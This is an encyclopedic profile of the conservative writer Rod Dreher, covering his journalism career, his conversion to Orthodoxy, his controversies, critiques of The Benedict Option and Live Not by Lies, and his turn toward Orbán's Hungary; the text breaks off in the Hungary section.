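# Rod Dreher: journalist, Orthodox Christian writer and cultural critic

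## Newspapers, blogging and the path to Orthodoxy

Rod Dreher (born 1967) is an American conservative journalist and Orthodox Christian. For two decades, in books and a near-daily blog, he has argued that the West is losing Christianity and that believers must prepare for the loss. He is best known for *The Benedict Option* (2017), which proposes that Christians build close communities partly apart from secular society, and for an interview that helped make JD Vance, now the US vice president, a public figure. In *Rod Dreher's Demons*, a profile for The Atlantic, Worth (2026) found that Dreher's work expresses a cultural despair that many religious conservatives share. Linker (2026), a friend of Dreher's who sharply disagrees with him, agreed with Worth that this despair has helped lead toward tyranny.

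### Career

Dreher grew up in St. Francisville, a small town north of Baton Rouge, Louisiana, and earned a journalism degree from Louisiana State University in 1989. He began as a television critic at The Washington Times, according to a 2024 profile in Deseret News. He later reviewed films for the South Florida Sun-Sentinel and became chief film critic of the New York Post. Shortly after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he joined National Review, a conservative magazine. In 2003 he moved to Texas, where he wrote editorials and a column for The Dallas Morning News. In 2006 he started a blog called Crunchy Con at the religion website Beliefnet.

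He left the newspaper in 2009 to direct publications at the John Templeton Foundation in Pennsylvania, which funds research on science and religion. The foundation wanted him to help edit an online magazine and write a blog for it. The magazine soon closed, and the foundation's rules kept him from blogging anywhere else. He left in August 2011 for The American Conservative, a small magazine critical of the Republican mainstream.

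Dreher began blogging at the magazine in the summer of 2011, according to his last post there, *The Years, Like The Oysters, Came By The Dozen* (2023). His first, *Rod Dreher is back. Let joy be unconfined, &c.*, announces his departure from Templeton. Some accounts date the blog to 2008, but he was still writing Crunchy Con for Beliefnet in September of that year, as Useem (2008) noted in her interview with him, *On the Spiritual Perils of Religion Writing*.

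The blog ended in March 2023, though Penguin Random House's *Rod Dreher* page, like several others, still lists him as a senior editor. The American Conservative's *Rod Dreher* page lists him as a contributing editor who was a senior editor for twelve years. His daily writing now appears in Rod Dreher's Diary, a Substack newsletter.

### Crunchy cons

In 2002, while at National Review, Dreher wrote an essay about conservatives who bought organic vegetables, worried about the environment and distrusted big business. He called them "crunchy cons", after the granola that Americans associate with the hippie left. They were traditionalists, mostly religious, who valued conservation, frugality and local life and doubted that the free market always served those things. He expanded the essay into a 2006 book, *Crunchy Cons*, with a subtitle about a plan to save America "(or at Least the Republican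 Party)".

Dreher told Oppenheimer (2024), in *American Demons*, that the book grew out of the ways a traditional Catholic life put him at odds with Republican orthodoxy. In his view, a true conservative tries to live in harmony with what T. S. Eliot called "the permanent things", which may or may not coincide with a party's ideology. He could not see, for instance, how a faithful Christian could be as hostile to conservation as many Republicans were.

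This first break with the party was limited and did not change his views on sexual morality. It did not begin with foreign policy either. He backed the Iraq War in 2002 and 2003, and only later concluded that his high-minded arguments had hidden a wish to see Muslims suffer for September 11. The lasting idea from *Crunchy Cons* was that culture matters more than politics. In his opening post of 2011, Dreher complained that American conservatism was "far too caught up in politics" and asked for something less ideological, concerned with how people find purpose and order.

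### From Methodism to Rome, and from Rome to Orthodoxy

As a boy, Dreher was a "Christmas-and-Easter Methodist", according to the Washington Post profile *Rod Dreher is the combative, oversharing blogger who speaks for today's beleaguered Christians* (Heller, 2017). At seventeen he visited Chartres Cathedral in France and felt certain that God had spoken to him there. He entered the Catholic Church in 1993.

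Dreher described leaving the Catholic Church in a long essay of October 2006, "Orthodoxy and Me", which a website for converts later reprinted as *Crunchy Con's Conversion Crisis* (2010). The essay begins in 2001, when he learned that priests at a Carmelite parish in the Bronx had molested a teenage immigrant whose mother had sent him to them for counselling. When the boy's father complained, the Archdiocese of New York offered him a cheque if he would let its attorneys handle the matter. He walked out and hired a lawyer. Tom Doyle, a priest who had ruined his career by speaking up for victims, warned Dreher that this path led to places "darker than you can imagine".

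Early in 2002, the trial of the Boston priest John Geoghan made clerical abuse a national scandal, and Dreher attacked the bishops' conduct in National Review. Many Catholics wrote to him. Horace Patterson, a father in Kansas, told him about a son who had killed himself after fifteen years of depression. Not long before his death, the son had revealed that the parish priest had molested him as an altar boy. A prominent archbishop asked Dreher why he was still Catholic if he did not trust the bishops.

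For some time Dreher remained Catholic by reasoning that corrupt clergy do not make Catholic teaching false and that the Eucharist is valid whoever celebrates it. Then he and his wife found a parish they trusted in Dallas, and he discovered that one of its priests was under suspension in Pennsylvania after formal accusations of abuse. The pastor had judged the man innocent and put him to work without telling the parish or the bishop. Dreher conceded that nobody had proved anything against the priest, but the deceit was enough to end his trust.

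The family began to attend St. Seraphim's, an Orthodox cathedral in Dallas, because the Catholic Church recognises Orthodox sacraments as valid. They found beautiful worship and a congregation that shared the same beliefs. Dreher studied the theological case only after that. He read about the First Vatican Council, which proclaimed the pope infallible in 1870, and found that he could not believe the doctrine; "if that falls, it all falls", he wrote. He also came to think that for Christians truth is a person, Christ, as well as a set of propositions, so he had more reason to belong to a church in which he grew more like Christ than to one in which he grew bitter. The family became Orthodox in the summer of 2006, and their conversion was public by 12 October, when Reason's *Crunchy Conversion!* (2006) mocked it.

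He hoped to pursue theosis in his new church, the union with God that Orthodoxy teaches is the intended end of human life. He described it to Oppenheimer as a union of mind, body and spirit and said the search for it runs through all his books.

A Catholic critic writing at Beliefnet objected that most of Dreher's testimony concerned the sins of Catholics and the comforts of Orthodoxy, and that very little of it concerned whether Catholic teaching was false. The critic also argued that Dreher would find in Orthodoxy whatever he had found unbearable in Catholicism. The description of the essay is fair. Dreher covers the arguments about the papacy in a few lines, and he admits to having suspected himself of "trying to talk yourself into something". The dispute is over whether the kind of life a church produces is evidence for its claims. The critic thought it was not, and Dreher had thought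 the same as a young Catholic. When a friend worried about raising children in an American parish, he replied that the only question was whether Catholicism was true.

Dreher put much of the blame on himself. He had joined what he thought of as the intellectual "A-Team" of Christianity, spent whole evenings discussing the Church without mentioning Jesus, and let anger on behalf of victims become an idol. In a later newsletter, he concluded that a mostly intellectual conversion is less secure than the convert realises. He also said he chose Orthodoxy because his descendants would be "better able to withstand modernity" in it, a concern that anticipates his later work. He took Benedict of Nursia as his patron saint.

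### Confession as a method

"Orthodoxy and Me" was 5,700 words long, and by 2008 it was the most read and most discussed post on his blog. It set the pattern for his later blogging. Dreher writes about an event in the news or in his own life within hours, at length and in the first person, quotes long passages from other writers, and draws a conclusion about the state of the West. No editor at The American Conservative saw his posts before they were published. He took his laptop on every holiday and screened readers' comments himself. Heller reported that by 2017 the blog averaged 1.3 million page views a month. His Substack had more than 21,000 subscribers in late 2024.

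Dreher has been frank about why he blogs. In 2011 he wrote that his silent year and a half at Templeton had changed him for the better, but in his 2023 farewell post he called it one of the most depressing times of his life, because he found he could not write without an audience. His relatives in Louisiana learned to tell him "don't blog this!", and he admitted to Useem that a writer has no moral right to make other people's lives public.

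Oppenheimer, a secular liberal who has read nearly all of Dreher's books, has two views of him. In one, Dreher suffers the troubles of modern life himself and gains insights that a liberal would miss. In the other, he idolizes one thing after another (the Catholic Church, his family, Hungary), collapses when it fails him, and escapes into the next epiphany before he has learned much from the last. Oppenheimer also asked why Dreher could be so contemptuous online when his books are gentle. Dreher conceded that he sometimes goes too far, which he called a professional hazard of social media, but said his faith did not require him to hold back in a "malicious age".

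### Two memoirs of Louisiana

Dreher's sister Ruthie, a schoolteacher, had stayed in St. Francisville, married her high-school sweetheart and raised her children across a gravel road from her parents. She died of lung cancer in September 2011, in her early forties. Dreher saw how the town had supported her through the illness, and at the funeral he and his wife decided to move there from Philadelphia. *The Little Way of Ruthie Leming* (2013) uses her story to argue for rootedness, in keeping with the crunchy-con preference for local life. It argues that a career like his offers freedom and interest but takes people away from those who would look after them when they are ill, and that most who make that trade do not see what they have given up until late.

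The experiment went badly. His family regarded the newcomers as city people and never accepted them. Dreher had mononucleosis for more than three years, which his doctor attributed to anxiety, and during that time he read Dante's *Divine Comedy*. He was finishing a book about it when the Boisi Center (2014) at Boston College interviewed him. In the interview he emphasized that Dante lost power in his city and then had to work out how to live. In *How Dante Can Save Your Life* (2015), he concludes that he had made idols of family and place, and above all of his father, who represented both. He and his father reconciled shortly before his father died.

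The second book weakens the first book's case more than Dreher admitted at the time. If love of home can be idolatry, and a close community can shut out a returning son, then closeness alone doesn't make a community good. He came close to saying this in 2023, when he wrote that everything in the Ruthie book was true, "But not, as I discovered, the whole truth." He had written it so soon after the events that it told only half of the story, though persuasively.

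### OCA Truth

Dreher told Useem in 2008 that he would not investigate scandals in his new church, because his faith could not survive doing so again. Within three years he had joined a dispute over a scandal there. The Orthodox Church in America (OCA) had only about 30,000 paying members. Walsh (2012), in *Cirque d'OCA*, gives the fullest account of its troubles. Since 2006 a layman named Mark Stokoe had run a website that published evidence of financial misconduct at the top of the church. In February 2011 the bishops put the church's head, Metropolitan Jonah, on sixty days' leave and asked him to undergo a psychological evaluation, which Stokoe's site reported. On 3 March a rival site, OCATruth, defended Jonah, with posts by someone who signed himself "Muzhik", Russian for "peasant".

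Two weeks later Muzhik wrote that Stokoe was gay and lived with his partner, reproduced the obituary of Stokoe's mother as evidence, and argued that this should keep him off the church's governing council. Muzhik declined to print Stokoe's home address but described how to find it. At the end of April Stokoe published leaked emails that identified Dreher as one of the site's two writers, and Muzhik turned out to be Dreher. OCATruth had called itself independent and denied any link to Jonah. The emails showed that Dreher got his view of the quarrel from Joseph Fester, a priest in Jonah's circle, and advised Fester on how to handle the press.

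Dreher gave his side that October in *What I wish every bishop would get*. He said he had used a pseudonym to keep bad publicity away from his employer, then the Templeton Foundation, and that a bishop had exposed him by reading Fester's email, "probably illegally". He still thought Jonah's enemies had spun much of their evidence, though he found some of Jonah's leniency toward errant clergy indefensible. "I never should have gotten involved", he wrote. As Muzhik, he had also argued that Stokoe's site made personal history a legitimate subject when it attacked Fester's, and that Stokoe's home life was no secret. Concern for his employer explains the pseudonym but not the claim of independence, which misled readers on the point they most needed to judge.

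When Jonah resigned under pressure in July 2012, Dreher called the bishops "a pack of ravening wolves" in *Metropolitan Jonah Ousted* (2012). The bishops then charged that Jonah had covered up a rape accusation against a priest. Silk observed in *Whaling on Jonah* (2012) that within ten days Dreher was ready to believe the worst of Jonah.

### The post on Tommy Curry

On 8 May 2017 Dreher published *When Is It OK To Kill Whites?*, a short post about Tommy Curry, a black philosopher at Texas A&M University. He quoted Curry as saying in a recorded interview that for black people to be equal "some white people might have to die", cited other recordings in which Curry disparaged whites, and called it all "racist bilge". He objected more to what he saw as a double standard, because the university had changed its rules on speakers after a visit by the white nationalist Richard Spencer, whose speech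 Dreher thought far milder.

Snopes (2017), the fact-checking site, transcribed the December 2012 interview. Curry was discussing the film *Django Unchained*, in which an escaped slave kills slaveholders, and a joke about it by its star, Jamie Foxx. He talked about the history of black self-defence against lynching and slavery, and complained that Americans defend gun ownership for whites but fall silent when black people claim the same right. The sentence Dreher quoted comes from a passage on how that tradition should be understood. The post included none of this context. Curry received death threats serious enough for police to keep a constant presence near his home. The university's president called the remarks "disturbing", and a week later expressed regret for any misunderstanding.

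Dreher told Snopes that he had not contacted Curry and saw no need to, because public words should be clear without further explanation. In a follow-up, *Tommy Curry: An Aggie Palpatine*, he denied distorting Curry's words. He argued that the talk was more than a history lesson because Curry had said that earlier black people lived in a world "very much like ours today". He also pointed to a paper in which Curry asks whether violence against whites could be justified. Curry answered that he had written it as a graduate student and that posing such questions is a philosopher's job.

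The transcript supports Dreher on one point, that Curry meant his history to apply to the present. But Curry was applying a right to armed self-defence, including against the police. A reader of Dreher's post would have thought Curry had set out conditions for killing people because they were white. Calling Curry or having an editor might have prevented that misunderstanding.

### The end of the blog

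Dreher's lack of an editor became an issue again in March 2023, when Caleb Ecarma reported in Vanity Fair that a single donor, the California banking heir Howard Ahmanson Jr., had paid all of Dreher's six-figure salary and was withdrawing the money. *Rod Dreher's funder pulls the plug* (Fea, 2023) quotes the report at length. Two people familiar with Dreher's magazine said that he could publish without revision or legal review. They traced Ahmanson's unease to a 2021 post on circumcision that included a crude schoolboy memory, and said that Dreher's lurid passages about gay sex had added to it. One source paraphrased the donor's verdict as "This is too weird." The sources also said that the magazine had settled a defamation suit in 2022 over a post accusing a Kentucky high-school student of bullying and of promoting "LGBT consciousness".

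Ahmanson did not comment, so the account of his reasons rests on anonymous sources. Dreher confirmed the funding when he thanked Howard and Roberta Ahmanson for it in his farewell post, which he published after learning of the Vanity Fair story. He did not dispute the account there or explain why the money had stopped. He said he had written important things but also "stupid things", such as the circumcision post, and ended with a joke about that post. *Rod Dreher, an Appreciation* (2023), by the editors of the magazine he was leaving, called him perhaps the most incisive cultural commentator of the moment.

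According to Ecarma's sources, an editor was to review any column Dreher wrote for the magazine afterwards. He moved his daily posts to Substack, where readers pay him directly. A subscription cost five dollars a month at the time.

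## The Benedict Option and Live Not by Lies

Dreher first raised the idea behind his best-known book, *The Benedict Option: A Strategy for Christians in a Post-Christian Nation*, in *Crunchy Cons* and developed it on his blog over the next decade. The book came out in March 2017. In a column that the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reprinted as *The Benedict Option* (2017), Dreher's friend David Brooks, a New York Times columnist, called it the most discussed and most important religious book of the decade.

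In *The Benedict Option*, Dreher argues that the West has lost its shared moral language and that politics cannot restore it. He takes the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling in *Obergefell v. Hodges*, which legalised same-sex marriage across the United States, as evidence that Christians who keep the traditional teaching are now a minority. He concludes that they should put their effort into close communities, schools and habits of prayer that can carry the faith to their children.

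### A lost moral language

Dreher starts from *After Virtue* (1981), by the Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre. Moral thinkers in the tradition of Aristotle held that human life has a purpose and that the virtues are the qualities a person needs to fulfil it. On that view, "she is a good woman" can be as factual as "this is a good watch", because both judge a thing by what it is for. Enlightenment philosophers gave up the idea of a purpose, kept most of the moral rules, and tried to justify them by reason alone. MacIntyre thinks they failed, and that people now use moral words as if they appealed to a common standard when they are really expressing preferences, a condition he calls emotivism. He argues that disputes over abortion or war never end because each side reasons correctly from premises that the other rejects.

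MacIntyre ended the book by comparing the modern West to Rome during its fall. At some point, he wrote, people of good will stopped propping up the empire and built new communities in which moral life could survive. He argued that the West had reached a similar point and was waiting for "another—doubtless very different—St Benedict". Dreher quotes the whole paragraph at the head of his *Benedict Option FAQ*, which The American Conservative published in 2015.

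Dreher also offers a history and some survey evidence. *City of Rod* (2017), Bruenig's critical review for the journal Democracy, summarises the history, which begins with William of Ockham, a fourteenth-century friar who denied that the material world has any built-in purpose, and runs through the Reformation, the Enlightenment and industrial capitalism. The surveys come from the sociologist Christian Smith. In 2005 he and Melinda Lundquist Denton coined the term "moralistic therapeutic deism" for the belief, common to most American teenagers, that God wants people to be nice and happy and is needed mainly when something goes wrong. *Life In 'The City Of Rod'*, Dreher's reply to Bruenig, cites Smith's later work, which found that only 40 percent of the young Christians surveyed said their moral beliefs rested on the Bible or some other religious sensibility, and that 61 percent of the 18-to-23-year-olds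 saw no moral problem at all in consumerism.

These figures are good evidence that many American Christians have a shallow faith, but weaker evidence that faith has become shallower, since they include no earlier generation for comparison. Dreher himself suspects that Americans had long held much the same beliefs behind a Christian veneer.

MacIntyre rejected any association with the book. *"Trotsky and St. Benedict"—and Pope Francis* (Boyd, 2017) reports his remarks to an audience at Notre Dame that March. MacIntyre said that Benedict had meant only to found a monastic order, but his monks gave villagers schooling and liturgy, the villagers gave the monasteries recruits, and over centuries a local society grew up largely independent of feudal lords. In his view, a new Benedict would therefore offer a new kind of engagement with society, not withdrawal from it. He added that liberalism and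 conservatism are mirror images and that one should avoid both. He also said that the movement's promoters had apparently read only one sentence of his work.

Dreher answered in *Old Notre Dame Man Yells At Hallucination* (2022) that MacIntyre was denouncing a book he had never read. Dreher had arranged for him to receive a copy in 2017, and MacIntyre had thanked him by email. A few years later, Dreher asked him after a public session to read it, and MacIntyre sat in silence. Dreher concluded that MacIntyre disliked the book because conservatives liked it. Dreher accepted MacIntyre's diagnosis and was looking for a way to live with it, but he did not claim to follow MacIntyre exactly.

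Dreher and MacIntyre agreed about Benedict more than this quarrel suggests. More than a year before MacIntyre's lecture, Dreher had written in the FAQ that Benedict wanted only a place to pray and laid the foundations of a new civilization without knowing it. They disagreed about what had gone wrong. MacIntyre, a former Marxist, thought the market and the state acted as one, and the title of his last chapter pairs Benedict with Trotsky. Boyd reads MacIntyre as wanting people to serve on school boards and join community health drives. Dreher conceded in the FAQ that he had concentrated on moral and spiritual matters and needed to think more about economics. A friend had suggested Mondragon, the federation of worker cooperatives founded by a Basque priest, as a model.

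### Politics and love of neighbour

Dreher thinks the religious right expected too much of politics. For thirty years its leaders treated advancing God's kingdom as more or less the same as advancing the Republican Party, and neglected the formation of Christians. He thought Donald Trump less dangerous to Christians than Hillary Clinton would have been, but called it delusional to expect Trump to turn the culture around.

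Bruenig, a Christian of the left, shares Dreher's view that liberalism and Christianity conflict. But she objects that Christ commands people to love their neighbours, and in a democracy much of what neighbours need comes through law. She writes that politics cannot save a soul, but it can get a sick child treated or let a mother take time off after a birth. She argues that small virtuous communities still need politics, and borrows an example from the scholar Thomas Osborne: if two fishing crews quarrel and no judge has authority over both, the stronger crew wins. Withdrawal may have been acceptable when subjects had no say in their laws, but citizens do have a say. She also doubts that Christians were the "powerless, despised minority" Dreher described, since Neil Gorsuch, a defender of religious liberty, was then on his way to the Supreme Court.

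Dreher thanked her for a thoughtful negative review and said that Christians must stay in ordinary politics, "if only to protect our religious liberty interests", but asked what they would do when they lost. In *Rod Dreher on SPP, Bendict Option* (2017), a post from that October, he also defined politics more broadly, as how people order their common life. This definition includes local charitable work, which he expected to become the main kind of politics open to traditional Christians.

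This answers the charge that Dreher wants Christians to stop voting, but it doesn't answer most of Bruenig's case. The only reason he spells out for staying involved in politics is to protect Christians themselves. Bruenig wants Christians involved to protect everyone else, and local charity cannot set the rules on health care or parental leave.

Later events partly supported each side of the dispute over whether Christians are powerless. In June 2020 Gorsuch wrote the Supreme Court opinion that extended federal job-discrimination law to gay and transgender workers. Three weeks later the court gave two religious schools wide freedom in hiring and firing teachers, and Justice Samuel Alito's opinion cited *The Benedict Option*.

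### Obergefell and the weight given to sex

In *The Benedict Option*, Dreher calls *Obergefell* the Waterloo of religious conservatism, though he sees the ruling as a sign of decline rather than its cause. He argues in his Benedict Option FAQ that the public accepted same-sex marriage quickly because it had already dropped the Christian understanding of sex and marriage. The ruling also matters to him for its legal consequences. He believes that if civil-rights law treats objections to homosexuality as it treats racism, religious schools and charities may have to close and believers may have to leave some professions.

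Rowan Williams, the former Archbishop of Canterbury, reviewed *The Benedict Option* for the New Statesman. He thought Dreher's strategy was the only one open to a traditional believer who wants neither revolution nor theocracy, and he noted the book's sharp criticism of greed. But he objected that it gives far more room to same-sex relations than to poverty, racism and war, and so confirms the impression that traditional Christians care only about sexual ethics.

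Dreher replied in *Rowan Williams On The Ben Op* (2017) that nobody proposes to restrict a church school over its views on race or war, while the lawsuits over religious liberty concern gay rights. He added that Williams's own Anglican Communion was splitting over sexuality, and that the meaning of marriage matters more to the future of church and society than current arguments about race or war. His legal point is sound, and it explains why a book about institutional survival would dwell on sex. But whether sex deserves the same prominence in a book about how Christians should live depends on his claim about marriage, which Williams disputes.

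Williams also found a "dispiriting lack of confidence in public argument" in the book. Dreher agreed that he lacked this confidence and thought his doubts were justified. He wrote that Americans had come to emote rather than reason. He suggested that Williams ask Nicholas Christakis of Yale and Bret Weinstein of Evergreen State College, two professors whom student protesters had confronted, how well argument had worked for them.

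### Race and lost privilege

Dreher had praised the Reformed philosopher James K. A. Smith's work on how habits of worship form people, but Smith became one of his harshest critics. In a Washington Post article quoted in *Why Isn't Jamie Smith Alarmed?*, a post on the Presbyterian blog Old Life, Smith wrote that Dreher's alarm has a "whiff of privilege threatened rather than witness compromised" and that the world whose loss Dreher laments tends to be white.

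Dreher cited research by two sociologists who found that the United States was on the same secularising path as Europe, and said that a believer who was not alarmed by it had his head in the sand. Old Life records that he also took up the literary scholar Alan Jacobs's suggestion that some critics were engaged in "motivated reasoning", and added the saying that a man will not see something if his paycheck depends on his not seeing it. Smith had also accused Archbishop Charles Chaput of mourning white privilege. In a reply that a reader quotes under In All Things' *iAt Book Club*, Dreher found it funny to accuse a member of the Prairie Band Potawatomi of this.

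Both men were guessing at motives, and neither guess bears on whether Christianity is declining. But Smith's point is a fair objection to how Dreher frames the problem. In the FAQ, Dreher borrows his central question from a Baptist theologian, who asks how the church should live as a minority in a culture where it was once the majority. Black American Christians never had that kind of power to lose. Smith ends his longer review, *The Benedict Option or the Augustinian Call* (Comment, 2017), with Martin Luther King Jr. and the Montgomery bus boycott, an example of a church that drew on strong religious practice to change the law.

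### What the monks did, and what Dreher takes from them

Benedict of Nursia, born about 480, left Rome in disgust at its decadence and lived as a hermit near Subiaco. He organised the followers who gathered around him into monasteries and wrote a Rule that most monasteries in western Europe later adopted. The Rule divides the day into prayer, work and reading. Monks vow obedience, stability, which means staying in one monastery until death, and conversion of life, which means a lifelong deepening of repentance.

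Dreher applies principles from Benedict's Rule to families and congregations, though he does not ask his readers to become monks. He argues that every other aim should come second to serving God, and that work should be as holy as prayer. People should stay in one place and commit themselves to it. A community needs boundaries and has to exclude beliefs that defeat its purpose, but it should welcome strangers. It should also keep a sense of proportion, since legalism and cults of personality have ruined many such experiments.

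His favourite example, described in his Christianity Today article *Benedict Option's Vision for Christian Village*, is a group of Catholic families in San Benedetto del Tronto, on Italy's Adriatic coast. The group began with college friends who worked with troubled young people and stayed together after graduating. In 1993, with their bishop's encouragement, they became an official Catholic association and jokingly called themselves the Tipi Loschi, "the usual suspects". They now number about 200 and try to be useful to the ordinary city where they live. They run three cooperatives with charitable aims and a school named after G. K. Chesterton, and help one another with everyday tasks.

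Brooks admired much in the book but feared that separate, like-minded communities would breed narrowness, prejudice and moral arrogance. Dreher shares this fear, and his Christianity Today article describes an example. In Eagle River, Alaska, Orthodox families bought land around their cathedral to live within walking distance of it. One couple who moved away missed the life so much that they sold their house and came back. But the community also lost many members in a dispute over how strictly to live. Its priest told Dreher, "If you isolate yourself, you will become weird." Dreher had himself suffered in a close community, in St. Francisville. He gives good advice for avoiding the danger but proposes no structure that would prevent it. The Eagle River families split even though no one intended to be narrow.

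Another complaint is that none of this advice is new. Bruenig wrote that no evangelical in her home town of Arlington, Texas, would be surprised to be told to pray together, homeschool and avoid pornography. "Exactly right!" Dreher replied. He said he was asking the church to be the church, and that he would have had no book to write if it had been doing so.

### Does the book advise withdrawal?

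Dreher wrote in Christianity Today that the Benedict Option "does not mean withdrawal from the world by any means". In an interview with Plough, *Building a Communal Church*, he said the charge that he wants to run to the hills "drives me crazy".

Earlier in the same article, though, he defines the Benedict Option as the "strategic withdrawal" that MacIntyre foresaw. Dreher writes in the book that "The public square has been lost", which Patheos' *The Benedict Option* identifies as a major theme. His advice on how to begin, quoted in St. Eutychus' *Benedict Option or Golden Rule?*, is to "Secede culturally from the mainstream. Turn off the television. Put the smartphones away". He advises Christians to stop piling up sandbags against the flood and build an ark. The book closes with the monks of Norcia, Benedict's birthplace, who survived the earthquakes of 2016 because, in Dreher's words,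 they "headed for the hills".

In *The Benedict Option*, Dreher recommends partial withdrawal. He asks Christians to take their attention, their children's education and much of their hope away from mainstream institutions while still living among their neighbours. In WORLD's 2015 *Rod Dreher explains the 'Benedict Option'*, he said Christians should stay involved and also make a "strategic retreat". Critics who picture compounds in the woods have misread him, though his own imagery led them to that reading.

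James Smith asked why a culture as far gone as Dreher believes would be ready to welcome Christians when they come out of the ark, and he found no reason in the book to expect it. Dreher's answer, given to Bruenig, is that the monks saved Christian civilization because they were not trying to. They sought God, and the effects spread over centuries. That is a reason to be faithful without counting results, but Dreher's subtitle calls this a strategy, and as a strategy it rests on one historical case.

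### Soft totalitarianism

In his reply to Bruenig, Dreher had urged readers of his blog to fear the dystopia of *Brave New World* as much as the one in *1984*. *Live Not by Lies: A Manual for Christian Dissidents*, published in September 2020, builds on that warning. He writes that the book began with a phone call in 2015 from an American doctor. The doctor's elderly mother, who had been a political prisoner in communist Czechoslovakia, had said that events in the United States reminded her of the communist takeover. Dreher asked other people who had fled the Soviet bloc, and many felt the same. He then travelled to Russia and central Europe to interview Christians who had resisted communism.

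*Live Not by Lies* takes its title from an essay that Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn released in February 1974, as the Soviet authorities arrested and expelled him. Solzhenitsyn argued that the regime depended on everyone taking part in its lies. He asked people never to sign, say or applaud anything they believed to be false, and to walk out of a meeting when the lying began. He did not ask them to shout the truth in public squares, which took more courage than most people have.

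Dreher follows Hannah Arendt, the German-born political theorist, in distinguishing totalitarianism from ordinary dictatorship. Dictatorship requires obedience, while totalitarianism also involves controlling what people think and deciding what counts as real. Dreher calls it soft when it works through the fear of losing a job, a reputation or a comfortable life instead of the fear of prison. He told Oppenheimer that the new form is closer to Huxley than to Orwell. The state in Orwell's novel watches, tortures and rewrites the past, whereas people in Huxley's willingly give up their freedom for pleasure and a drug that takes away distress. Dreher argues that Christians who follow moralistic therapeutic deism, a religion about feeling good, will have no reason to refuse that exchange.

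In Dreher's account, private companies hold much of the power. He says big business took sides in 2015, when large corporations threatened to boycott Indiana until the state amended a religious-freedom law. Technology firms collect detailed records of what people buy, read and say, and customers accept this for the convenience. He cites China's experiments with "social credit", which reward and punish citizens for their conduct, as an example of what a government could do with such records. He fears that banks and employers could do something similar without government orders.

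The second half of the book is about resistance. Dreher's model is Tomislav Kolaković, a Croatian priest who came to Slovakia in 1943 and told young Catholics that the communists would rule after the war and persecute the church. He organised small groups to pray, study and plan, under the motto "See, judge, act", and these groups became the core of the underground church. Dreher also describes the Bendas of Prague, a dissident Catholic family. Václav Benda went to prison, and his wife Kamila read books, including Tolkien's, aloud to their children for hours every day. Dreher draws on these lives to advise readers to refuse to say what they do not believe, teach children history that people around them would rather forget, meet in small groups, make friends with dissidents who are not Christians, and learn to accept suffering.

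Dreher says that the press almost ignored *Live Not by Lies* but that it sold 200,000 copies in the United States, mostly by word of mouth, and became by far his biggest seller. He attributes its success to its release soon after the pandemic began and the murder of George Floyd set off protests. Angel Studios released a four-part documentary series based on the book in 2025.

Critics object that social pressure in a democracy is not totalitarianism. An American who loses a job over an opinion can sue, find another employer, vote for a different government, or publish a book about it. Kolaković's students could do none of these things, and using the same word for both situations makes theirs seem milder than it was. Dreher grants that America has no gulag and says he uses the word "soft" to mark the difference. He argues that a system's claim over people's minds makes it totalitarian, and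 that those who lived under the hard version are well placed to notice the early signs. As an example, he told Oppenheimer that concern for "so-called 'vulnerable minorities'" had produced a society where people could not speak the truth about some things for fear of hurting someone.

The émigrés' testimony deserves attention, but Dreher sought out people who shared his worry, so their memories cannot show how common that view is among those who fled communism. His claim is also hard to test, because under his definition comfort and free choice can count as evidence of control. Many large companies retreated from diversity programmes in 2024 and 2025 under political and consumer pressure, which counts against his claim because elections and boycotts do not normally weaken a totalitarian system so quickly.

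Oppenheimer asked what Dreher would conclude if America in 2054 looked much as it did in 2024, or a little better. Dreher said he would be delighted to have been too alarmist but did not expect it. He compared his contemporaries to the pagan elites of fourth-century Rome, who assumed Christianity would pass if they kept quiet and waited. He recalled a pastor from Portland, Oregon, who had thought *The Benedict Option* alarmist when he read it but called it prophetic three years later.

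*The Benedict Option* is about Christians who drift from the faith because the surrounding culture is pleasant, while *Live Not by Lies* is about Christians who may suffer for keeping it. In both, Dreher asks families and small groups to do the work that public institutions no longer do, and he assumes that believers will lose. The columnist Ross Douthat, whom Dreher quotes in *The American Conservative*, called him the spokesman for those who want a plan to survive a "long night" more than a vision for transforming a decadent society. Within a year of the second book's publication, Dreher was in Budapest, where Viktor Orbán's government gave him a hope in state power that is absent from both books.

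## Hungary, JD Vance and the split on the American right

Dreher first met Viktor Orbán, who governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026, at a conference on religious liberty in Budapest in 2019. In 2021 Dreher took a paid fellowship at the Danube Institute, a Budapest think tank funded by Orbán's government, and the next year he moved to the city. In *What I Learned in Hungary*, Dreher (2026) recalled that he went to Hungary after an unhappy divorce and wanted to find out whether American conservatives could learn from Orbán's political ideas.

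### A government that uses its power

Those ideas belong to national conservatism, a movement that favours national sovereignty, limits on immigration and the use of state power for conservative ends. Jan-Werner Müller, in *Caesar Wept* in the London Review of Books, treats it as one of three strands of "post-liberal" thought that emerged in the United States over a decade. Dreher signed an early statement of this thinking, "Against the Dead Consensus", in First Things in March 2019. Its signatories complained that conservatives before Trump had failed to slow, let alone reverse, the decline of family stability and communal solidarity.

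Orbán restricted immigration and supported families with public money. His party barred gay couples from adopting and required identity papers to give a person's sex as recorded at birth. *Rod Dreher on Five Wild Years in Hungary* (2026), the Danube Institute's farewell to Dreher, describes what attracted him as a mixture of social conservatism and social democracy.

Dreher supports the Hungarian model because he believes liberals control business, the media and culture. If so, a conservative party can win elections and still lose the country unless it uses the state against those institutions. In *Does Hungary Offer a Glimpse of Our Authoritarian Future?*, a 2022 report for The New Yorker, he told Marantz that he found it inspiring to see Orbán do this without apology. He also thought liberal democracy was ending and would give way to an illiberalism of the left or of the right, and he would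 choose "the side that isn't going to persecute me and my people".

Dreher at first doubted that Americans could copy Orbán. In *'Why Hungary?' The New Yorker Asked Me*, a 2021 post in The American Conservative about his interview with The New Yorker, he said the future would belong either to Orbán or to George Soros, the Hungarian-born financier who funds liberal causes. But in the interview he said the United States was too multicultural to unite around an explicit cultural nationalism. By 2022, "American Orbanism" was starting to make sense to him because Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, was using state power against "woke capitalism", and JD Vance was saying similar things.

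### Bringing Americans to Budapest

In April 2021 Dreher urged Tucker Carlson, the Fox News host he considered the most important conservative in America, to visit Hungary. Carlson was already thinking about a trip but had run into red tape, so Dreher assured government ministers and one of Orbán's closest advisers that Carlson "could be trusted". That August Carlson broadcast from Budapest for a week and interviewed Orbán for an audience of about 3.2 million, according to The New York Times' *How the American Right Fell in Love With Hungary* (2021).

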